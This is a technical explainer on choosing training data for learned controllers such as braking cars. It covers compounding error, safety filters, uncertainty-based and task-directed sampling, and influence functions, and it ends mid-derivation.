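# Targeted Data Collection for Safer Learned Controllers: Uncertainty, Influence and Random Sampling

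## Learned controllers and the situations their data miss

A controller is the rule a machine uses to decide what to do next from what it observes. Engineers traditionally wrote such rules by hand, using equations that describe the machine. A learned controller is instead built from recordings of a human at work or of the machine's own trials. Such controllers tend to work well in situations where they have plenty of data and badly where they have little, and data are often scarce for the situations in which a mistake does most harm. Targeted data collection aims to fix this by choosing the next training data with a score computed from the current model or data, which random collection does not use. Researchers have studied in theory, in simulation and on some real machines whether the score is worth the effort and whether it makes the controller safer.

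### States, actions and policies

A car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when a stationary obstacle appears in its lane. The car's *state* x is the information needed to work out what happens next, which here is the gap D to the obstacle and the speed v. The *action* u is what the controller can set, in this case how hard to brake, up to a limit b of perhaps 8 m/s² on dry asphalt. Full braking stops the car within v²/(2b), or about 56 metres. The *dynamics* f turn a state and an action into the next state, xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ), and the *policy* π picks an action for each state, uₜ = π(xₜ). This notation follows *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025), and most of the literature uses similar notation.

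In *behaviour cloning*, engineers record an expert, often a human driver, and fit the policy directly to the recordings. In the formulation given in *IF-CPS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), training minimises the average difference between the policy's action and the expert's over all recorded state-action pairs, as in ordinary curve fitting. Engineers can instead fit the dynamics by training a *world model* on recorded triples of state, action and next state to predict what an action will lead to. The model can then be used to compare candidate actions at every step, or the controller can be trained in it beforehand. *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) builds on DreamerV3, which trains its policy entirely on simulated runs generated by the world model.

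Sparse data harm these designs in different ways. If every recorded driver began to brake 150 metres from the obstacle, a cloned policy that is 60 metres away at full speed can only extrapolate. A planner needs *support*, or data coverage, for combinations of state and action, including actions that no sensible driver took. It also picks the action with the best predicted outcome, so it favours actions whose outcomes the model overrates. Liu and colleagues describe a vicious cycle in which the model generates implausible runs outside the region where its predictions are reliable, the policy learns from them, and the worse policy then gathers worse data.

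### Rare danger and compounding error

Ordinary operation supplies few of the examples that would help. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) reports hard-braking rates in California and Virginia, measured through Google's Android Auto platform, of about 0.003 events per mile on controlled-access highways and 0.02 to 0.03 on local roads. There were between two and eight police-reported crashes per million miles. A thousand highway miles at 60 mph take nearly seventeen hours and contain about three hard brakings. If each lasts three seconds, nine seconds of the recording show the manoeuvre that the car in the example needs. When the driverless-car company Waymo assembled *WOD-E2E* (2025), a dataset of unusual driving scenes, automated mining kept 0.1% of the miles searched, and manual review cut that to about 0.03%.

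Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, explain why adding more of the same data improves safety slowly. A neural network learns by averaging, over many examples, the direction in which its parameters should move. Suppose that only a fraction ρ of examples carries information about safety and that the rest add only noise that averages to zero. If the size of an example's contribution also does not depend on whether it is informative, the variance of the ordinary average is at least 1/ρ times that of an average that ignores the uninformative examples. When ρ is one in a million, this factor is a million. Both averages use the same sample, so the theorem concerns noise in learning and does not show that rare events are easy to collect. Liu and Feng add that the informative set should include near-misses as well as crashes, because a network needs examples of danger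 handled well to tell a good response from a bad one.

A second difficulty concerns what the controller does to its own inputs. A policy cloned from the drivers who brake at 150 metres may brake slightly late or slightly softly. The car is then closer and faster than any driver in the recordings was at that point, the policy's next action is less reliable, and the state drifts further from the data. This is *compounding error*, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give its basic arithmetic. Let a cloned policy err with probability ε per step in the states that the expert visits. One might expect about Tε mistakes in T steps. But after the first mistake the system may be in a state the expert never visited, where nothing limits the error rate, and in the worst case every remaining step goes wrong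 as well. Summing over the possible times of the first mistake gives a total of order T²ε, and the formal bound is

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε,

where J is the expected total cost over T steps, each step costing between 0 and 1, and π* is the expert. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100 the extra cost can reach 10, against the 0.1 that naive counting suggests. The bound is tight, in that some problems do show quadratic growth.

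The worst case is even worse for continuous actions such as steering and braking. Simchowitz and colleagues construct problems in which disturbances die away by themselves and the expert is smooth and deterministic, but any smooth, deterministic imitator makes errors in operation that exceed its errors on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. Their proof uses two systems that the demonstrations cannot distinguish. Any such imitator that closely matches either system's expert destabilises one of the two systems. More elaborate policies, such as those that commit to several actions at a time, can avoid the exponential error in this construction. If the system itself may be unstable, no method that learns only from expert runs can avoid it. However, plain cloning does limit the error when the expert's runs spread widely enough over the states around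 the usual path.

### The collection loop

Engineers usually gather more data in rounds. They train a controller or world model, score candidate situations by how much each would help, collect data in the highest-scoring ones, retrain and test. The score may estimate how uncertain the model is about a situation, or how strongly an example influences the controller. The test situations should be chosen without using the score. Otherwise a rule that collects unusual situations will look good because the test contains the same ones.

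The meaning of "collect" varies. Sometimes the data already exist, as in a fleet's driving logs, and the task is to choose which clips to label or train on. Selecting a clip of hard braking takes little effort, but no score can find one if the logs contain none. In other work, researchers steer the system to a chosen state, for example by sending a test car at a foam obstacle at 30 m/s or starting a simulator in that state. This creates data that no log contains, but involves some danger if the car is real. Researchers also use scores to remove data. Li, Li and colleagues deliberately corrupted some demonstrations, used a score to find the ones most responsible for bad behaviour, deleted them and retrained. Deletion can correct a controller that has learnt from tailgaters, but it adds no data about states that nobody visited.

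### What "random" means

A claim that targeted collection beats random collection depends heavily on which random rule was used for comparison. Under *uniform sampling*, every clip in a pool, or every state in a range, has the same chance of selection. Uniform sampling from driving logs yields little hard braking because the logs contain little. By contrast, if states are sampled with the gap drawn evenly from 0 to 200 metres and the speed from 0 to 40 m/s, the car is already too close to stop in about one state in six. Fewer than one in twenty states lie within five metres of the line between stopping and crashing. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026) give that scarcity as their reason for targeting, because runs that barely avoid a violation are informative but uniform sampling seldom produces them.

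With *random actions*, the collector either chooses the machine's actions at random or adds noise to those of a competent policy. This can work well. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) add noise of a fixed size to an expert's actions while the expert is in control, so that the recordings show recoveries from small deviations. They prove that if the expert can recover from disturbances, this is enough to keep errors from compounding exponentially, without querying the expert further. On a simulated running robot, large enough noise performed about as well as more advanced methods that collect data in repeated rounds.

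The third common form, *more of the same policy*, is to run the current controller again and keep all the resulting data. Ross and colleagues do this in their training loop, with an expert afterwards supplying the right action for each state visited. Its advantage over new expert recordings is that it reaches the states that the controller's own mistakes lead to. But a controller that rarely makes serious mistakes will yield few examples of them. To compare collection rules fairly, researchers should state which random rule they used and give every rule the same budget of miles, labels or simulated steps.

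### Which outcomes measure safety

Studies of data collection report several outcomes, and improving one may not improve another. *Prediction error* is the distance between what a model or policy outputs and what a recording contains. Averaging this error hides rare failures. A position error of 20 metres in one situation out of a thousand adds only 2 centimetres to the mean. Prediction error is also usually an *open-loop* measure. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that open-loop tests score a policy in the states the expert visited, while *closed-loop* tests let the policy drive and score it in the states it reaches itself, so compounding error shows up only in closed-loop tests.

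*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares eight driving methods on an open-loop and a closed-loop benchmark. Trajectory prediction error had no significant correlation with the closed-loop driving score (ρ = −0.36, p = 0.43), though eight methods are too few to rule out a moderate one. A composite open-loop score that includes safety terms correlated with the driving score at 0.90. Its collision term alone correlated at only 0.45, partly because nearly all the methods scored close to the maximum on it.

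*Task success* measures whether the machine did its job, but a car can reach its destination while driving too close to other cars all the way. Liu and colleagues tested their uncertainty-guided method against DreamerV3 on a simulated highway. It raised the average reward from 375 to 476 and the distance driven from 391 to 502 metres, but crash intensity, where lower is better, also rose, from 2,449 to 3,064. If crash intensity is a total over the same runs, it hardly changed per metre. Either way, better driving performance did not bring a clear gain in safety.

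*Regret* is how much worse the chosen action turns out than the best one available. It reflects safety only as far as the cost function does, and it can miss the error that led to a collision. For example, a car travelling at 30 m/s will hit an obstacle 40 metres ahead whatever the controller does. Full braking then has zero regret, even though an earlier choice made the collision unavoidable. The *failure rate*, the share of runs or miles that end in a collision or another violation, measures safety directly, provided that the test includes high-risk situations and the controller drives in closed loop. However, estimating a low failure rate takes many runs. A hundred runs without a failure are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of about 3%.

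### Safe sets, safety filters and barrier functions

The car 40 metres out has not hit anything yet, but it is not safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the *constraint set*, the states that currently break no rule, from the *safe set*, the states from which the system can keep obeying the rules. A car two feet from a wall at 100 mph is in the constraint set but outside the safe set. *IF-CPS* uses "safe set" differently, to mean the whole constraint set. The *maximal* safe set contains every state from which some policy can avoid failure indefinitely (*Safety with Agency*, 2025). For the braking car, it consists of the states with D greater than v²/(2b).

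A *safety filter* keeps the system inside such a set while changing the controller's actions as little as possible. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) divides it into a monitor that measures how close danger is, a fallback policy, and a mechanism that controls when and how to intervene. Hobbs and colleagues describe an example from May 2016, when an F-16 pilot lost consciousness in a turn. The aircraft's collision-avoidance system, which is a safety filter, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

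Many filters rest on a *control barrier function*, a function h of the state that acts as a safety margin: positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, require that at every state in the region considered some available action u satisfies

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that action and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. In one line: the margin may shrink, but only at a rate that falls to zero as the margin runs out. In discrete time the condition becomes h(xₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − η)h(xₜ) (*Safe Control Design through Risk-Tunable Control Barrier Functions*, 2023), so that with η = 0.1 a single step may use up at most a tenth of the margin left. The filter then picks, among the actions that satisfy the inequality, the one closest to what the controller proposed.

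Ames and colleagues also show how to find h. They choose an emergency manoeuvre and define h as the smallest margin that would occur if the system began it now. For the car, the manoeuvre is full braking, which gives h = D − v²/(2b). With α(h) = γh, the form that Dallas and colleagues use, and γ = 1 per second, the inequality becomes u ≥ b(1 − h/v). At 30 m/s and a gap of 87 metres or more, it requires no braking and does not restrict the controller. At the same speed, it requires braking at 7 m/s² when the gap is 60 metres, and full braking at 8 m/s² at the edge of the safe set, about 56 metres.

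All of this assumes that the model of the dynamics is correct. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid when the real system differs significantly from that model, and *Physical AI* (2026) adds other conditions, including fresh state estimates and a corrective action that the machine can actually perform. If the road is damp and the tyres can deliver only 6 m/s² of deceleration, the car needs 75 metres to stop. A filter that assumes 8 m/s² still counts a gap of 60 metres as safe, and the car hits the obstacle at about 13 m/s with the brakes fully on. An engineer could have corrected the value of b beforehand with recordings of hard braking on damp roads, which ordinary driving seldom provides.

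## Choosing data by model uncertainty

Nobody had recorded hard braking on damp roads, so the safety filter used the wrong value of b. An engineer might notice one such gap, but a controller with many inputs has too many to find by hand. Uncertainty scores automate the search by estimating, for each candidate situation and action, how poorly the existing data determine the model's prediction.

### Noise and missing knowledge

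A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. One is noise, or *aleatoric uncertainty*. A car that brakes equally hard ten times on the same gravel will stop in ten slightly different places, and more runs will not remove that variation. The other is *epistemic uncertainty*, which *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) defines as uncertainty from limited data or imperfect learning. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, so a collection score should measure only that.

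Simple models allow an exact calculation. In *Bayesian linear regression*, the outcome is y = wᵀφ plus noise of variance σ², where φ is a list of features and w holds the unknown weights. Before any data arrive, the weights follow a normal distribution with mean zero and precision (inverse covariance) Λ₀. After samples at φ₁, …, φₙ, the precision and the epistemic variance of the prediction at a point φ are

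Λ = Λ₀ + (1/σ²) Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ,  v(φ) = φᵀΛ⁻¹φ.

A new measurement at φ would scatter around the prediction with variance v(φ) + σ². The recorded outcomes appear in neither formula, so an engineer can work out what a sample is worth before collecting it. A sample at p lowers the variance at another point q by

Δv(q) = c(q, p)² / (v(p) + σ²),

where c(q, p) = qᵀΛ⁻¹p is the covariance between the prediction errors at the two points. Aoki, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Oriented Active Learning of Residual Dynamics for Model Predictive Path Integral Control*, use this formula to choose a vehicle's actions while it drives.

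A *Gaussian process* needs no fixed list of features. Its kernel k(z, z′) specifies how closely the outputs at two inputs should resemble each other, and usually falls with the distance between them. The variance is

v(z) = k(z, z) − k_zᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k_z,

where K holds the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs and k_z those between z and each training input. Far from the data k_z is nearly zero, so the variance returns to its starting value k(z, z). The formula for Δv still holds, with c(q, p) now the process's own covariance.

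### A braking example

Suppose a linear model predicts a car's next state from the features (x, u), where x is the present state in scaled units and u is now the commanded acceleration, which is negative for braking. The prior precision is the identity matrix I, the noise variance is 1, and the data are 100 samples of gentle braking at (1, −0.5). The epistemic variance is then about 0.01 at that point and 1.83 at hard braking, (1, −2). The table gives the variance at hard braking after one more sample, for the linear model and for a Gaussian process with the same data and noise and the kernel exp(−(u − u′)²/2).

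| Sample added | Linear model | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.83 | 0.90 |
| Gentle braking (1, −0.5) | 1.83 | 0.90 |
| Coasting (1, 0) | 1.54 | 0.88 |
| Hard braking (1, −2) | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Arbitrary action (1, 1) | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Full acceleration (1, 2) | 0.33 | 0.90 |

In the linear model, new variation helps much more than additional routine data. A single hard stop reduces the variance to 0.65, whereas another hundred gentle stops would reduce it only to 1.81. But careful targeting adds almost nothing here, because one arbitrary sample at (1, 1) does nearly as well as the hard stop. The routine samples all have the same ratio of x to u, so they determine only one combination of the two weights. Any sample with a different ratio helps to determine the other. The arbitrary action is as far from the routine one as hard braking is, but in the opposite direction. Full acceleration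 is even farther away, so it reduces the variance more than hard braking does.

For the Gaussian process, the opposite of the second lesson holds. Its kernel allows hard braking to behave unlike anything else the car does, so only samples of hard braking help much in predicting it. Whether targeting is worth the effort therefore depends on how well data from one part of the system's range predicts behaviour in another. A rule that chooses actions at random can do very well if a few parameters govern the whole range and the actions vary enough. It will do worse if the tyres grip in one regime and slide in another.

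### Ensembles and information gain

Neural networks have too many weights for the exact formulas to be practical, so engineers often train an *ensemble* of M networks from different random starting points. If fⱼ(z) is the prediction of network j and f̄(z) is the average, their disagreement is

s²(z) = (1/(M − 1)) Σⱼ (fⱼ(z) − f̄(z))².

The networks usually agree where the data constrain their predictions tightly and disagree elsewhere. If each network also estimates the noise, the average of these estimates gives an estimate of the aleatoric uncertainty, and s² estimates the epistemic uncertainty. Some rules don't use the model and instead measure how few recorded examples lie near a candidate.

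*Expected information gain* states the aim more generally. Let H be entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is, and θ the unknown quantity that the collector wants to learn. The score of a candidate z is the average fall in the entropy of θ once the result y comes in:

EIG(z) = H[θ | D] − E_y H[θ | D, (z, y)].

When θ is the whole model and the noise is normal, this equals ½ ln(1 + v(z)/σ²) for both models above. In the linear example, it is 0.005 for another gentle stop and 0.52 for a hard one. But θ need not be the whole model. *Variational Sequential Optimal Experimental Design using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lets the designer put weight on the parameters or on a particular prediction.

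### Steering a machine toward uncertain states

A collector can rank recorded clips by the model's uncertainty, but a machine collecting new data must first reach a state where the model is uncertain. To record hard braking from 30 m/s, for example, a car must accelerate to 30 m/s, and the data from that acceleration may not improve the model.

A planner handles this by looking several steps ahead. *Exploration via Planning for Information about the Optimal Trajectory* (Mehta, Char and colleagues, 2022) describes a common scheme. The planner generates many action sequences, simulates each in the learned model and scores the simulated runs. It carries out only the first action of the highest-scoring sequence, adds the result to the data and plans again. An ordinary controller scores a run by its predicted reward, while an explorer uses the summed entropy of the model's predictions along the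 run, so the same procedure drives the system toward uncertain states.

A plain sum counts some information more than once, because ten successive moments of one hard stop are largely redundant. Scoring the run as a whole by ½ ln det(I + Σ/σ²), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the predictions along the run, corrects for this overlap.

Planners can also explore while performing a task. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes controllers that add an information term to the task's cost function, so they make small probing moves during the task. In the paper's vehicle example, training data from a previously unsampled region reduced the model's uncertainty. Because the controller keeps larger margins where the model is uncertain, it could then achieve a lower cost without violating its constraints.

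The idea of choosing actions to improve a learned model goes back at least to speculative work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991, and by 2018 several groups were testing it with neural networks. *Learning Awareness Models* (Amos, Dinh and colleagues, 2018) simulated a robotic hand above an object that it could sense only by touch. The hand had 13 motors and 132 sensor readings. The planner chose actions to maximise the entropy of the predicted readings over the next 100 steps, which made the hand interact with the object. Models trained on these data worked better for control, but the planner still needed random noise to produce enough variety.

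Di Palo and Valpola (2018), in *Improving Model-Based Control and Active Exploration with Reconstruction Uncertainty Optimization*, used a different score, the error of a second network trained to compress and reconstruct stretches of recorded behaviour. They treated a large error as a sign that the behaviour was unfamiliar. After 10,000 steps of random exploration, they continued exploring either at random or by seeking high reconstruction error. Uncertainty-guided data cut the mean squared prediction error from 44.8 to 26.2 on a simulated chemical process and from 10.3 to 7.6 on a simulated drone. The gain on a four-legged robot, from 7.5 to 6.4, was smaller than the spread between repetitions. These comparisons measured prediction error, not control performance.

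Researchers still use uncertainty to find weakly supported parts of a model. *RENEW* (2026) repairs world models using preference judgements between pairs of simulated runs. It starts those runs more often in states where the model's epistemic uncertainty is high, and recomputes the uncertainty after every round.

### How uncertainty scores fail

**Chasing noise.** Suppose that the braking car has also made 1,000 stops on a gravel verge where the noise variance is 25. The estimate of the average outcome there has a variance of only about 0.025, so another stop would add almost no information. But the total predictive variance is 25, compared with 2.83 for hard braking on asphalt. If the score is based on total variance or raw prediction error, the car will keep returning to the gravel indefinitely. Amos and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming a deterministic world in which only the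 object's hidden properties varied. When outcomes are noisy, the score has to separate the noise from the uncertainty that more data can reduce, which is difficult when the noise itself has to be learned from few samples.

**Confident errors far from the data.** Every variance formula assumes that the model's form is correct. In the linear example, adding 100 samples at (1, 1) to the 100 routine ones would reduce the variance at hard braking to 0.05, even with no hard stops in the data. If the tyres begin to slide at u = −1.5, the prediction at −2 is wrong, but the score does not reflect the error because it relies on the same assumption of linearity that made the arbitrary sample so useful.

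Neural networks can fail in the same way. Berger and colleagues found this in the kind of world model that the Dreamer family uses, which turns images into a compressed internal state and predicts how that state changes. They trained such models on four simulated tasks and measured the disagreement among five additional predictors during predicted runs of 50 steps. They also executed the same actions in the simulator and compared the predicted body positions with the actual ones. Runs that began in unfamiliar states showed high disagreement at first, but it soon fell to the level of familiar runs while the position error kept growing. The predicted runs had apparently returned to states that were well covered by the recorded data, although the same actions led elsewhere in the simulator. The models also overestimated the reward.

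A planner may therefore overlook exactly the runs it should try. A simulated hard stop could come to resemble the gentle stops in the data, with low disagreement and a good predicted outcome. Berger and colleagues cite the method of Liu and colleagues, which raised the reward on a simulated highway without a clear gain in safety, as one of those that rely on uncertainty estimates in such models. In their own experiments, one-step disagreement remained informative, so checking a model against real observations every few steps is safer than trusting a long simulated run. Berger and colleagues suspect that better uncertainty estimates alone cannot fix the problem, because it arises from how the model represents the state.

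*Active Learning based on Data Uncertainty and Model Sensitivity* (Chen, Klushyn and colleagues, 2018) had already shown a small version of this failure. Its artificial dataset had a gap in the middle, and an entropy-based rule missed it because the model's entropy there was low. A score that also measured how abruptly the output changed across the model's internal representation found the gap and reduced the error with fewer samples.

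A car's model can be very uncertain about reversing at full throttle, but data on that is of little use if the car never needs to do it. Aoki and colleagues tested the effect of seeking out uncertainty on a simulated off-road vehicle that had to reach a goal within ten seconds while learning how the terrain affected it. They ran each method 135 times on maps they had not used for tuning. With frequent model updates, the vehicle succeeded in 72.6% of runs when it learned from whatever it met on its way, 68.1% with a bonus for uncertain states, and 65.2% with a bonus for the joint information along a run. With rarer updates, all three methods scored between 68% and 69%. A controller that learned nothing reached 82.2%, probably because the others learned corrections in the wrong places, which made their predictions worse where they mattered.

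### Combining reward with uncertainty

The obvious remedy is to value uncertainty only where it bears on the task. Ball, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2020), in *Ready Policy One*, train the policy that collects data to maximise

(1 − λ) R + λ σ(R),

where R is the total predicted reward of a run and σ(R) sums, over its steps, the standard deviation of the reward predictions in an ensemble. Disagreement about the next state counts only if it changes the predicted reward. When they replaced σ(R) with disagreement about the next state, the results were lower on all four of their simulated walking, hopping and swimming tasks.

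The weight λ is at most 0.5, so reward always counts for at least half. In each round, the algorithm chooses λ from a set of candidates. It raises the probability of values that led to data the current model predicted badly, since the model can learn most from such data. On a noisy system, this feedback would itself favour noisy data. Another rule ends a round of collection once new samples vary mostly along the same main directions as those already gathered.

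Ball and colleagues compared this adaptive method with a reward-seeking policy plus random noise and with a fixed λ of 0.5, using ten random seeds. After 100,000 steps on a simulated running robot, the median rewards were 390 for the adaptive method, 261 for reward-seeking and 283 for the fixed λ. On the hopping robot, they were 620, 487 and 570 respectively, but the difference between the adaptive method and the fixed λ was not statistically significant. More weight on uncertainty was associated with faster learning on three tasks and slower learning on the hopper, which supports adjusting λ.

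The uncertainty term's contribution to the gain is less clear. With λ fixed at zero and the stopping rule in place, the hopper still reached 604 and the runner 319. With adaptive λ but no stopping rule, the hopper reached 596, but the runner fell to 248, below plain reward-seeking. Avoiding redundant samples seems to have mattered about as much as seeking uncertain ones.

### Information about the best trajectory

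Mehta, Paria and colleagues (2021), in *An Experimental Design Perspective on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replace the weighted sum with a single question: which sample would reveal most about the best way to do the task? They take θ in the information-gain formula to be the *optimal trajectory* τ*, the sequence of states that the best policy would pass through. Computing the entropy of a whole trajectory is impractical, but information gain is symmetric. What a sample reveals about the trajectory equals what the trajectory would reveal about the sample:

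EIG(s, a) = H[s′ | s, a, D] − E_τ* H[s′ | s, a, D, τ*].

*An experimental design perspective on model-based reinforcement learning* (Mehta and Neiswanger, 2022) explains the calculation in three steps. The algorithm first draws many versions of the dynamics that are compatible with the data. It then plans the best trajectory in each version, which requires no new data. Finally, it adds each planned trajectory to the data as if it had happened, measures how much this reduces the entropy of the prediction at the candidate (s, a), and uses the average reduction as the score.

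Suppose the braking car starts close to an obstacle and the Gaussian process describes its dynamics. Nearly every planned trajectory contains hard braking. Those trajectories would remove much of the uncertainty at u = −2, so a real sample there scores high. Full acceleration is at least as uncertain, but no sensible plan includes it, so a sample there scores close to zero.

In this first version, the collector may query any state and action, which usually requires a simulator. The main test of interest was a nuclear fusion task in which a controller must hold the pressure of a simulated plasma at a target. A task counted as solved when the controller matched a planner that had the true dynamics. In 2022, Mehta and colleagues extended the method to data collected along continuous runs, scoring the information in a whole run jointly. They also added a harder task with plasma rotation as well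 as pressure. The table gives the median number of samples each rule needed over five seeds. All rules used the same kind of Gaussian-process model.

| Simulated plasma task | Trajectory information | Reward-seeking | Uncertainty-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure, 2021 test | 96 | 36 | Not solved |
| Pressure, 2022 test | 46 | 76 | 276 |
| Pressure and rotation, 2022 test | 201 | Over 500 | Over 500 |

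Seeking uncertainty alone did badly in all three tests. Results for reward-seeking were more mixed. In the 2021 test, simply trying to do the task took barely a third as many samples as the elaborate score. A controller that tries to hold the pressure steady visits the states it needs to learn about, and on an easy task that may be enough. On the harder task, the trajectory score was the only rule with this model to succeed within 500 samples. The best alternative, a reward-seeking planner with an ensemble of neural networks, needed 400 samples, about twice as many as the trajectory score.

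The 2021 experiments also show why the score helps. On a simulated robot arm, the model trained on trajectory-directed data was less accurate at random points than the one trained by uncertainty sampling, but more accurate at the points the planner used. Choosing between the models by average prediction error would therefore have led to the worse controller.

Later fusion work applied a related approach, *Bayesian optimisation*, to a real machine. This method usually chooses each trial by balancing its predicted performance against its uncertainty. *Multi-Timescale Dynamics Model Bayesian Optimization for Plasma Stabilization in Tokamaks* (2025) reports finding heating settings that stabilised the plasma in four of eight experiments on the DIII-D reactor, a 117% improvement on earlier experiments with the same configuration. Because the comparison is with past runs, it does not isolate the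 effect of the selection rule.

The trajectory score is too slow for a moving car, since each planning round took 75 seconds on the rotation task. Aoki and colleagues use a faster substitute that runs 20 times a second. Their controller already simulates 32 candidate action sequences at every step. For each, it applies the Δv formula to find how much an observation in the next 1.5 seconds would reduce the uncertainty about four seconds ahead on the same path. It then multiplies the result by a weight that is larger for sequences that do the task well. In the off-road test, this weight raised the success rate from 77.0% to 91.9% with frequent model updates and from 67.4% to 95.6% with rare ones. The terrain forces were synthetic and free of noise, so a real vehicle may benefit less.

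A task-directed score can also miss danger because of how engineers define the task. Mehta and colleagues' score averages over the task's starting situations, and in practice their algorithm draws one per round. If a sudden obstacle appears in one start out of 10,000, almost none of the planned trajectories contains hard braking, so a sample of hard braking scores close to zero however uncertain the model is. To make the score useful for safety, engineers have to include emergencies among the starting situations far more often than they occur on the road, and penalise collisions heavily in the reward. They also need a safe way to collect the samples that then score highly.

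## Choosing data by influence on the controller

Uncertainty scores identify situations in which the data determine the model's predictions poorly. Influence scores instead estimate how a quantity chosen by the engineer, such as the error on a test run or the value of the car's control objective, would change if training gave one example more weight or left it out. The direct method is to delete the example, retrain and compare, but this takes one training run per example. Influence scores avoid this retraining by estimating the change from a model that is already trained.

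### Deriving the influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted the standard formula from robust statistics. Let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z when the model has parameters θ, and let R(θ) be the average loss over n examples. Training ends at the minimum θ̂, where the gradient is zero:

∇R(θ̂) = 0.

Now give the loss on one example z a small extra weight ε. The minimum moves to θ̂ + Δ, where the gradient of the new objective is zero:

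∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0.

For a small Δ, the first term is approximately ∇R(θ̂) + HΔ, where the *Hessian* H is the matrix of second derivatives of R. The original condition removes ∇R(θ̂). The effect of Δ on the second term is a product of two small numbers, so the derivation drops it. This leaves HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0, or

Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

A target Q that depends smoothly on the parameters then changes by about ∇QᵀΔ. Dividing by ε gives the influence of z on Q:

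I(z, Q) = −∇Q(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

Each example has weight 1/n in the average, so removing z changes Q by about −I/n, and adding a new example changes it by about +I/n. If a lower Q is better, helpful examples have negative influence.

The gradient ∇L is large for examples that the model fits badly. The inverse Hessian enlarges their effect in directions that the other examples barely constrain, so an example from a situation with little data can dominate. Koh and Liang demonstrated this with hospital records of about 20,000 diabetic patients, only 24 of them children under ten. They removed 20 children who had not been readmitted to hospital, leaving four, of whom three had been readmitted. The retrained model then misclassified many children in the test set. The cause was not apparent from the model's coefficients, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature marking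 children. But for one misclassified child, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

For a network with a million weights, H has a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid building it by estimating H⁻¹∇Q from products of H with vectors, which take little compute. They do this once per target and then need only one gradient product per example.

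The approximation is worst for rare examples. Suppose we add one hard stop to the 100 gentle stops in the earlier linear braking model, and its outcome lies 2.83 units from the prediction. Refitting moves the prediction at hard braking by 1.83 units, and removing the stop would move it back by the same amount. The influence formula estimates that removal would change the prediction by only 0.65 units, because H still includes the hard stop's own curvature. For a gentle stop, the estimate is within about 1% of the true change. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) describes how first-order estimates systematically understate the effect of highly influential points.

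### Adding up the effects of training steps

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, which is rarely true of large networks. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, instead follow the training process. Their method, *TracIn*, starts from a single step of gradient descent on example z with step size η:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ∇L(z, θₜ).

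To first order, this step lowers a target loss Q by

Q(θₜ) − Q(θₜ₊₁) ≈ ηₜ ∇Q(θₜ)·∇L(z, θₜ).

If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning from z also reduces the target loss. If they point in opposite directions, it raises it. The full score adds these products over every step that used z. Storing the parameters at every step would be impractical, so the usual version takes the sum over k saved checkpoints:

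TracIn(z, Q) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇Q(θᵢ)·∇L(z, θᵢ), for i = 1, …, k.

Here a positive score means the example helped. On a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the first-order estimate of each step's effect had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change in loss. Using checkpoints adds a further error, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also warns. Garima and colleagues found that one checkpoint from the middle of training tracked the step-by-step score better than the last one, because the gradients are small once the loss has levelled off.

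TracIn also differs from scores based on removing one example at a time, because it measures what each example contributed during training. Suppose the braking data contain two identical hard stops, each 2.83 units from the original prediction. Together they move the prediction by 2.22 units, but removing either one moves it by only 0.39, since the other remains. A score based on single removals would rate both as fairly unimportant. Garima and colleagues consider TracIn's approach an advantage when a dataset contains near-copies.

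However, TracIn has no inverse Hessian to discount redundant data. Before weighting by the errors, the gradient product in the linear model is 2 between a gentle stop and a hard one, and 5 between two hard stops. With the inverse Hessian, which accounts for the 100 gentle stops, these values become 0.016 and 1.83. TracIn gives the redundant gentle stops less weight only because the errors on them shrink during training.

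### From a removed trajectory to the cost of control

Both formulas also work with other targets. If Q is the error on a test recording, the score measures influence on prediction. To score influence on control, an engineer needs a Q that measures how well the controller works, and the gradient of Q with respect to the parameters that the data determine.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Functions for Data Attribution in Linear System Identification and LQR Control*, do this for a case in which each step has an explicit formula. They fit a linear model xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ to recorded trajectories by least squares. The parameters θ are the entries of A and B. For trajectory k,

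∇Lₖ = −2 Σ Φᵀ(x′ − Φθ̂),

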